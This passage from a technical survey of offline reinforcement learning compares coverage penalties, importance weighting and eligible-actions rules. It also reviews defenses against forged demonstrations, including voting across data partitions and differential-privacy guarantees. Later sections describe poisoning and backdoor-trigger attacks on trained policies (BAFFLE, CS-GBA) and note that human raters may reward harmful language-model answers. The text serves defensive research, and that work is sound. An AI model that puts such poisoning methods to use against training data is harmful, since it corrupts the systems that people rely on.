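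The guarantee also includes the largest error that approximate counting causes for any pair, multiplied by γR_max/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 9,900 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 100 times that reward. If the code grouped B with 999 records of A, B's penalty term would fall from 1 to 0.12, and the guarantee would be uninformative. Kim and Oh report that Count-MORL significantly outperformed existing methods on D4RL, the standard collection of simulated control tasks, and that allowing for uncertainty in the counts can improve the results.

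In *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to improve how the learner groups similar state-action pairs. They compare their method mainly with GPC-SAC, an earlier algorithm that divides the space of states and actions into a grid. A grid can put similar pairs in different cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a robot with 17 readings and 6 joints needs 10²³ cells.

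Their alternative trains an encoder to turn each pair into a list of 64 numbers, then splits the list into four parts and replaces each part with the nearest of 256 stored vectors. The labels of those four vectors form a code, and the learner counts the number of times, n, that each code occurs. The penalty at training step t is c · ln(t)/√n, where c sets its strength.

The penalty applies to actions that the current policy proposes, while another part of the training objective fits the value estimates of recorded actions to unpenalised targets. The recorded reward therefore pulls B's estimate towards 1, and the penalty pulls it down more often as the policy proposes B more often. This should limit amplification, but only after it has begun.

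Chen, Liu and colleagues want the penalty to shrink during training. Because ln(t) doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the penalty can shrink only if the counts grow, which the paper says they do. If the counter rises whenever training revisits a record, it measures repetition instead of evidence, and after 256 visits the factor 1/√n for B would have fallen from 1 to 1/16.

The method is also sensitive to how finely the codes divide the data. With one or two parts instead of four, training failed to converge on expert data from a running robot. It also failed without a clustering step that keeps all the stored vectors in use. In a check on small grids, the counts matched the true counts exactly. But those grids had few positions and four actions, so they did not test whether the encoder groups continuous states sensibly.

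### Disagreement and prediction error

Coverage can also be estimated without counting, for example by how much the members of an ensemble disagree. An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task from different starting points. Its members tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they have little.

Zhang and colleagues use the two Q networks that most offline algorithms already train. Their lower confidence bound is

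(Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − c · |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

Zhang and colleagues set c to 1, which makes the bound equal to the lower of the two estimates, a minimum many algorithms already use. In their new step, the learner shifts the policy's action a short distance in the direction that raises the bound. It uses the shifted action both to compute next-state values and to train the policy. The allowed distance falls to zero during training. They report that this improved two existing algorithms on D4RL, including TD3+BC.

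In *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead measure how much estimates of the update target disagree. They report that this measure was significantly closer to the true one-step error than the alternatives they tested. Comparing a measure with the true error is a more direct check than a benchmark score, but a measure can be accurate for most state-action pairs and still miss a few rare ones.

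Random network distillation trains one network on the recorded pairs to predict the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is usually small for pairs like those in the data and larger for unfamiliar ones. The algorithm SAC-RND uses this error as a penalty.

Chen, Liu and colleagues compare several of these measures. The table averages their individual scores for fifteen walking and running datasets, three mazes and three robotic-hand tasks. PBRL penalises disagreement within an ensemble, and IQL has no explicit penalty for uncertainty.

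| Method | Measure of coverage | Walking and running | Mazes | Robotic hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Learned codes | 83.3 | 182.6 | 102.9 |
| GPC-SAC | Grid counts | 78.5 | 126.3 | 105.1 |
| SAC-RND | Random-network error | 82.3 | – | – |
| PBRL | Ensemble disagreement | – | 74.1 | 120.3 |
| IQL | None | 68.8 | 47.7 | 115.5 |

The learned codes did very well in the mazes, but both counting methods scored below IQL on the robotic hand. Chen, Liu and colleagues' method beat GPC-SAC on two of the three hand tasks but had a lower average, although they write that it outperformed GPC-SAC on these tasks. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gaps.

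### How importance weighting exploits poorly covered states

Some offline learners use importance weighting instead of a value network. Importance weighting estimates a new policy's value from the demonstrators' returns, multiplying each return by the amplification factors, π(a|s)/β(a|s), of the decisions that led to it. A common version, self-normalised importance weighting, divides the sum of these weighted returns by the total weight. For a policy that always takes B, every record of A gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is the reward of 1 from the single record of B.

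*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) identifies a related failure called propensity overfitting. A hospital's treatment policy can't choose which patients arrive. But if the policy gives a very sick patient a treatment other than the one recorded, that patient's bad outcome gets a weight of zero in the estimate. The policy then appears to do well because the estimate leaves out the sickest patients.

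Their example has two equally common kinds of situation. In the first, one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. In the second, half the actions give −1 and the rest give −5. The best policy averages 0. Suppose a small dataset contains only one positive reward. A policy can repeat that action in the situation where it was recorded and choose unrecorded actions everywhere else. Its estimated value is 1, because the estimate ignores records whose actions the policy doesn't choose. If it picks unrecorded actions at random, it earns about −3 in the second kind of situation, where the best possible reward is −1.

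No recorded reward in this example is misleading. A single record dominates because the search for a high estimate has removed the others.

Several standard precautions don't solve the problem:

- Separate validation data can show the same false gain, because the policy avoids similar patients there too.
- A penalty on the estimate's variance may hardly change when the policy avoids only a few patients.
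- Making all rewards positive removes the benefit of avoiding a record in plain importance weighting. It has no effect on the self-normalised version, where adding a constant raises every policy's estimate equally.

A threshold on the behaviour policy seems more promising because it forbids actions that the demonstrators rarely take, but it can still allow an action that is missing from the records of a particular state. The learned policy can choose that action there and drop the recorded outcome. With only one action recorded per state, the learner must also estimate β from other states, and the estimate may be too high or too low for the unrecorded actions. Liu and colleagues found that a model could predict the demonstrators' actions well and still be a poor guide to which actions to allow.

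### The eligible-actions rule

Liu and colleagues instead allow an action in a state only if the dataset records it in that state or a nearby one:

eligible actions in s = all a recorded in some state s′ with distance(s, s′) ≤ d

The policy gives every other action a probability of zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. These neighbourhoods surround states, while Mao and colleagues' surround recorded actions. Liu and colleagues considered a fixed number of nearest neighbours but rejected it because the nearest records can be very far away, which gives a false impression of coverage.

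The rule provably stops the policy from ignoring a whole neighbourhood. If the policy's probabilities change by at most L per unit of distance and there are |𝒜| actions, the ratios π/β for the records within d of any recorded state add up to at least 1 − dL|𝒜|. This bound holds because each ratio is at least π, since β can't exceed 1. A neighbour's π also differs from the central state's by at most dL, and the central state's probabilities for eligible actions sum to 1.

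With 25 actions and a distance of 0.8, this guarantee is informative only if L is below 0.05. As the dataset grows, the rule eventually allows every action in the support, so it doesn't permanently exclude good but rare actions.

Liu and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulator of brain tumours under chemotherapy, where they could measure the true value of each learned policy. They scored policies on a scale where random treatment gets 0 and the best policy from online learning gets 100. When the state left out some relevant information, the eligible-actions method scored 95.9. A threshold on β scored 77.0, and its estimated value on validation data was 16 points too high. When the state contained all the relevant information, the eligible-actions method scored 89.5, below the 100.0 of PQL, a pessimistic value-based method.

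### Results on sepsis data

The second test used hospital records of 14,971 patients with sepsis. Each record contained 44 measurements for each of up to 20 four-hour intervals. The 25 actions combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues estimated the doctors' behaviour policy from each state's 100 nearest neighbours.

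They evaluated the learned policies by importance weighting on 2,995 test patients. They also reported the effective sample size, which indicates how many patients' outcomes the estimate effectively depends on. The last column shows results for the policy saved during training that performed best on validation data, instead of the final policy.

| Method | Estimated reward (95% interval) | Effective sample size | Estimated reward, best saved policy |
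|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 92.3 (90.9–95.8) | 437 | 91.5 |
| Threshold on estimated β | 90.2 (87.2–93.3) | 298 | 88.0 |
| Variance penalty only | 86.9 (83.5–89.7) | 289 | 87.7 |
| BCQ | 25.6 (7.9–41.9) | 207 | 82.7 |
| PQL | 27.0 (13.4–42.5) | 218 | 84.4 |
| Doctors | 81.1 (79.8–82.2) | 2,995 | 81.1 |

The eligible-actions method did best in both comparisons, but its interval overlaps that of the threshold on β. Its lead shrank when Liu and colleagues estimated β with a neural network. In one such comparison of saved policies, it scored 85.0, compared with 84.7 for the threshold and 85.5 for the variance penalty alone.

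These are also estimates, because nobody treated patients with the learned policies. The test uses the same kind of estimator that the learners exploited in training, and Liu and colleagues themselves argue that using separate data doesn't remove the resulting bias. The tumour simulator therefore gives stronger evidence for the rule.

The weights from training show how much overfitting may remain. The threshold method put 0.1% of its weight on patients who died, and the eligible-actions method put 2.8%. The doctors' average reward implies that about 19% of the test patients died. (According to an appendix to the paper, over 60% of trajectories had zero reward, which doesn't fit that average.) Better treatment could explain part of the difference, but a policy with 0.1% of its weight on deaths would appear to save almost everyone.

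A larger distance d loosened the rule. Raising d from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the estimated reward on the training data from 91.6 to 99.1 but cut the effective sample size on the test data from 1,278 to 543. The estimated reward on the test data was highest, at 91.5, when d was 0.8.

The table includes only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation data. When Liu and colleagues dropped this requirement, PQL had the highest estimated reward of any method, 96.3. Its effective sample size was 1.27, so the estimate was effectively based on little more than one patient.

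### Whether any measure flags a memorised reward

A value network that has memorised B's reward outputs exactly 1 for B. If every member of an ensemble has fitted the same lucky reward, their disagreement won't reveal the error, and the same is true of IQL's two Q networks. Training each network on a random resample of the data would help, since about 37% of resamples would leave B out. If the networks trained without B output 0.5 for it, the ensemble's mean would be 0.82 and its standard deviation 0.24. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave B at 0.57, still above A. The penalty would have to exceed 1.3 standard deviations to put B below A.

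Random-network error has a similar weakness. The second network also trains on B's record, and enough repeated training can bring its error there close to zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that their encoder's loss was almost zero on the original data and clearly higher on random data. A measure like this can distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones but still fail to distinguish an action recorded once from one recorded a thousand times.

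The eligible-actions rule allows B at any probability in every state within distance d of its record. The variance penalty doesn't limit B either. For a policy that always takes B, only one record has any weight, and that record's reward equals the estimate, so the estimated variance is zero. However, a minimum effective sample size of 200 with 1,000 records, which is equivalent to a chi-squared limit of 4, would cap B's probability at about 0.064.

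Pseudo-counts are the most likely to flag B, because they don't depend on how well the value network fits the reward. They work if few records of A share B's code and if repeated training on one record doesn't raise its count. Like exact counts, they penalise good rare actions, a drawback that *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for pessimistic methods in general.

A learner could also estimate each record's value with networks that had never trained on it. B's reward of 1 would then be well above a prediction of perhaps 0.5. The gap would be the same if B really were a good action, so this check could show that an estimate depends on one record but not whether that record is misleading. To compare the measures, an experimenter could add single lucky rewards to a dataset and see which measures assign them more uncertainty than ordinary records.

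## Mistaken and malicious demonstrations

B's recorded reward of 1 could be misleading for any of three reasons:

- Chance: the reward is correct, but B pays 1 only a quarter of the time.
- Misscoring: the reward function gives B a 1 every time, although B is worth only 0.25 to the designer.
- Falsification: someone invented the record, or changed its action or reward.

A single record of B with a reward of 1 looks the same whether it resulted from chance, a faulty reward function or falsification, but the three cases diverge as records accumulate. Suppose a million decisions include 1,000 records of B. If the reward of 1 was due to chance, B's average is now near 0.25 and the learner picks A. If the reward function misscores B, all 1,000 records show a reward of 1. The count penalty has shrunk to 0.05, so B's lower confidence bound is 0.95 and the learner picks B. If someone falsified records,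 B's average depends on how many they added or changed.

More data and count penalties therefore correct only errors due to chance, not mistaken or malicious data. For example, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* that people who rate a language model's answers may reward harmful ones by accident or on purpose.

Correcting a misscored reward requires evidence from outside the rewards, and the demonstrators' choices can provide some. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the explicit reward but will then show it in the demonstrations. If competent people took B only once in 1,000 decisions, we have reason to doubt that B is worth twice as much as A. A density constraint always uses this evidence, while a count penalty gives it less weight as records of B accumulate.

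### Copies of a false record

Under the lower confidence bound with δ = 0.05, B overtakes A, scoring 0.48 to A's 0.45, once it has eight records with a reward of 1. If B were bad, it would rarely get these by chance, but a forger could produce them by copying the existing record seven times.

A larger dataset hardly helps if honest demonstrators never take B. Even against a million records of A, nine false records of B are enough to put B ahead. Honest records of B help much more. If the million decisions include 1,000 honest records of B that average 0.25, the forger needs about 615 false ones. Safeguards based on counts are therefore weakest for rare actions. A larger penalty, or a higher threshold for baseline bootstrapping, raises the number of false records needed but doesn't solve the problem.

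Deleting duplicates works only for some datasets. In the example, honest records of A are also identical, so deletion would leave one record of each action. When records contain continuous sensor readings, honest records rarely match exactly, so copies are easy to spot, but deleting duplicates would still miss a false record with slightly different readings.

### Counting demonstrators instead of records

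A learner could instead count how many different people took an action. If one person supplied all eight records of B, B's count would be one and its score would return to −0.48. A forger would then need accomplices or false identities.

This also makes A's estimate less certain. If 50 people supplied the records of A, A's penalty would rise to 0.21 and its score would fall to 0.29, so five people reporting a reward of 1 for B would be enough to put B ahead. The rule would also reject a good action that only one expert knew, no matter how often the expert repeated it. It would not correct misscoring, because everyone who took B would receive the same wrong reward.

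Survey statisticians count n records from one person as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) records, where ρ is the correlation between the errors in that person's records. Eight records count as eight if ρ = 0, as about 1.8 if ρ = 0.5, and as one if ρ = 1. Errors due to independent luck have a ρ of 0, but a forger can put the same error in every record, so a designer should assume a ρ of 1 for people they don't trust.

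Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, describe a related method that separates trajectories instead of people:

1. Divide the trajectories into groups, using a rule that looks only at the trajectory itself.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, take the action that the most policies choose.

Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. If the leading action is ahead by more than 2K votes, K changes to the dataset cannot alter the choice.

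Suppose the 1,000 records of A and B differ in other details, such as the time, and are split evenly into 50 groups. Only one group contains B's record. Even if that group's policy always takes B, A wins by 49 votes to 1, and 23 further changes could not reverse the result. Exact copies of B's record would all go into the same group, so they would still affect only one vote.

If the designer put all of one person's trajectories in the same group, the vote would in effect count demonstrators, so one person could change only one vote, however many trajectories they supplied.

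The vote also makes it harder for a good rare action to be chosen. B would need records in at least 26 groups, which takes about 36 records if they are spread at random. Under the lower confidence bound, B would need eight records.

Wu and colleagues point out that a few states may be much more vulnerable than the rest, such as the moment in the video game Pong when the ball reaches the paddle. Two versions of their method therefore add up votes over several recent steps, which they report significantly improves the guarantees. But the guarantee for a single decision is only that the learner would take the same action with or without the attack, even if the clean data already favour a bad action.

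### What a ratio cap promises against malice

A ratio cap limits malicious actions without having to identify them. Let e be the share of demonstrated decisions that are malicious. A quantilizer that imitates the top fraction q of the demonstrations raises the probability of each demonstration by at most 1/q. Adding up over all the malicious ones gives

probability of a malicious action ≤ e/q

| q | Limit if e = 0.1% | Limit if e = 1% |
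|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100% |

The protection disappears once q falls to e, because malicious demonstrations can then fill the whole top fraction. A forger who can choose the recorded rewards can make this happen, so the limit is a realistic worst case.

Copies count towards e, so the limit still holds when a forger duplicates a record. If the forger adds seven copies of B's record, e is 0.8%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer then chooses B in 8% of decisions and loses 0.02 per decision on average. The lower confidence bound rule chooses B every time and loses 0.25 per decision.

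Limits on average divergence also restrict malicious actions, but less predictably. With e = 1%, malicious actions can reach a total probability of 11% under a chi-squared limit of 1, and 36% under a KL limit of 1 nat.

The e/q limit restricts how often the learner takes malicious actions, but not how much harm each one does. If a malicious action does 100 units of harm, a learner with e = 1% and q = 0.1 could do 10 units of harm per decision on average, while the demonstrators do 1. The risk also grows with the number of decisions. If the learner makes 20 independent decisions, each with a 10% chance of a malicious action, the chance of at least one is 88%. Carey avoids this build-up in his experiments by ranking whole episodes, so if 1% of the demonstrated episodes are malicious, the 10% limit applies to a whole episode.

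The share e can also vary between states. A forger who controls 1% of a dataset might supply every record for one unusual state. In that state e is 100%, so even plain imitation gives no protection.

### Poisoned datasets with a hidden trigger

Backdoor attacks exploit this weakness. The attacker alters a dataset so that a policy trained on it behaves normally until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in its observations. In *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker can alter and publish the dataset but has no access to the environment or the training process.

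Researchers planted a trigger by altering 10% of the training records for three simulated robots and a simulated driving task, then trained policies on them with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, performance fell by an average of 3.4%. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, it fell by an average of 63.2% on the hopping robot, 53.9% on the running robot, 64.7% on the walking robot and 47.4% on the driving task. Those 20 steps were 2% of a robot episode and about 10% of a typical drive.

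The altered records paired harmful actions with high rewards, as B's record does. But 10% of a million records is 100,000, so the harmful actions were not rare. They were even more common in states with the trigger, where unaltered records were scarce.

The results also provide little evidence that value estimates caused the losses. Plain imitation, which ignores rewards, lost an average of 59.9% across the four tasks, compared with 63.4% for AWAC, 53.0% for IQL and 49.5% for CQL. If most of the demonstrated actions in states with the trigger are harmful, an imitator will copy them at an amplification factor of about 1. An experimenter could measure the effect of the false rewards by keeping the altered actions and training once with high rewards and once with ordinary ones.

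Gong and colleagues also tried further training on clean data, for a tenth as long as the original training. This changed performance with the trigger by between −0.9% and 8.1%. The clean data probably helped little because they contained almost no examples of what to do when the trigger appeared. Standard detection methods also did poorly, and one identified only two of the 36 poisoned policies.

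In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar attacker who could alter only 5% of the records in their main tests. They trained CQL, IQL and BCQ on data from moderately skilled behaviour. The table shows how much of its normal return each policy lost when the trigger appeared every ten steps.

| Robot | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 87% | 90% | 82% |
| Hopping | 98% | 97% | 48% |
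| Running | 39% | 49% | 29% |

When the trigger appeared only every 50 steps, the losses ranged from 1% to 26%. With a single burst of five steps, the running robot's loss was at most 4%.

The share of altered records predicted the harm poorly. Altering a different 5% of the records left CQL's return on the walking robot at 2,972 instead of 452. Raising the share to 10% roughly halved CQL's normal return on the hopping robot, which would make such an attack easier to notice.

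These harmful actions resemble B more closely than those in the earlier experiments, because Zhao and colleagues kept them close to recorded behaviour and paired them with falsely high rewards. Rules against unfamiliar actions therefore tend to allow them. However, the harmful actions were still common, making up 5% of a million records, or 50,000. The comparison also did not include plain imitation, so it can't separate its effect from that of the rewards.

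### Corrupted data and IQL's policy step

Yang and colleagues studied corruption without a trigger. They changed 30% of the records for the same three robots, altering the state, action, reward or next state, one at a time. Random corruption added noise or replaced the reward with a random number between −30 and 30. Adversarial corruption used changes meant to do more harm. They then tested the policies in unaltered environments.

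The table shows each method's average score across all the tests, and how far that fell below its score on clean data. EDAC and MSG penalise disagreement within an ensemble of Q networks. Robust IQL is the paper's own method.

| Method | Score, random corruption | Fall | Score, adversarial corruption | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 23.7 | 0.4% | 20.5 | 13.4% |
| EDAC | 23.5 | 68.5% | 21.7 | 71.2% |
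| MSG | 17.0 | 61.5% | 13.7 | 69.9% |
| CQL | 35.5 | 42.3% | 26.6 | 66.8% |
| Sparse Q-Learning | 33.8 | 45.0% | 25.8 | 57.5% |
| IQL | 43.6 | 31.2% | 33.1 | 46.0% |
| Robust IQL | 60.0 | 17.0% | 56.2 | 22.0% |

Plain imitation's score fell the least under corruption, but it started low because these datasets contain much poor behaviour. On datasets that were half expert data, imitation averaged 69.3 under random corruption, ahead of CQL's 64.2. The ranking also depended on what was corrupted. On the hopping robot, EDAC scored 100.8 with corrupted actions and 2.6 with corrupted rewards, while IQL scored 76.3 and 69.7.

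To find out why IQL held up relatively well, they removed or changed parts of it and tested each version with corruption in all four elements. IQL did worse with an expectile level of 0.5 instead of 0.7, and also without the expectile step. Returns dropped most when they kept the expectile step but trained the policy to maximise Q directly instead of imitating recorded actions. They fell almost to zero, far below those of plain imitation. They concluded that the supervised policy step was the main source of IQL's robustness.

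This fits the earlier account of amplification. One large error can determine which action a policy chooses if it maximises Q directly, whereas under weighted imitation the error also has to outweigh the action's rarity. The exponential weight also appears in the paper's proof. If corruption changes the values in a state by at most ζ and doesn't change the actions, it can change an action's probability in IQL's target policy by a factor of up to exp(2ζ/τ).

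The experiment does not show that weighted imitation is safe for an action like B. IQL used an inverse temperature of 3, which amplifies B much less than the 10 used in AntMaze. The corrupted records also rarely resembled B, which combines a bad action with a high reward. When only the rewards are wrong, every recorded action is still one the demonstrators chose, so copying some of them too often does limited harm. In the tests that removed parts of IQL, each element was wrong in 10% of records, so only about 1% had both a wrong action and a wrong reward.

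Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the return that IQL loses to corruption. Apart from ordinary imitation error, the loss is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² · √(M · ζ_total/N)

where N is the number of records, M is a coverage ratio like the one described earlier and ζ_total adds up the corruption over all records. They conclude that IQL is robust if ζ_total is small compared with N. But each record's contribution covers every action available in its state. In the example, one false reward for B therefore counts against all 1,000 records, and ζ_total/N is at least 1.5 instead of 0.0015. The bound is then above 2, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is more useful when false records affect only a few of many states.

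Robust IQL rescales the observations, uses the Huber loss to reduce the influence of very large errors, and takes a low quantile of the estimates from several Q networks. The Huber loss helped most. It treats small errors like ordinary squared error but limits how strongly a large error can change the estimate. It would not correct B's estimate in a table of values, because the only recorded reward is 1 and no other reward would move the estimate away from it.

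The quantile is more relevant to B. The Q networks disagreed more about corrupted records than about clean ones, so they had not all memorised the same false values. This is some evidence that disagreement can flag bad records inside a dataset. But the result is an average over a dataset with many corrupted records, so it does not show that disagreement would flag a single corrupted record with a plausible reward.

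### Limiting the influence of any small group of records

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how much a given number of altered records can reduce performance. They add noise during training to achieve differential privacy, a property originally designed to protect individuals' data. It ensures that changing up to r records changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If returns lie between 0 and b, this implies

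expected return with altered data ≥ e^(−ε) · (expected return with clean data − b · δ)

For example, suppose the clean data give an average return of 80 out of 100, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. The guaranteed return with altered data is then about 48.

Liu and colleagues report a guarantee that performance falls by no more than half when up to 7% of the training data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. COPA's bound on total reward requires discrete actions and a deterministic environment. The newer guarantee covers continuous actions and random outcomes, but it holds only with high probability. Its baseline is also a policy trained with noise, which may perform worse than an ordinary one even on clean data.

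The inequality applies to any score computed from the trained policy, including its return when a trigger is present. A guarantee that holds up to 7% would therefore cover the 5% budget in the 2026 backdoor experiments but not the 10% Gong and colleagues used.

The same property limits how much the learner can amplify B. When δ is close to zero, a guarantee that B's probability can fall by at most half also means that it can at most double. If training without B's record produced a policy that took B 0.1% of the time, training with it could raise this to at most 0.2%. By contrast, exponential weighting raised B's probability to 13% at τ = 0.1. But if the guarantee covers 7% of the data, even 70 honest records of a good B among 1,000 could not raise its probability above 0.2%.

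The limit is the same whatever caused the wrong records. If the reward function misscores only B, and B makes up 0.1% of the dataset, the misscored records are well within the 7% limit. If it misscores A, almost every record is wrong and the guarantee does not apply.
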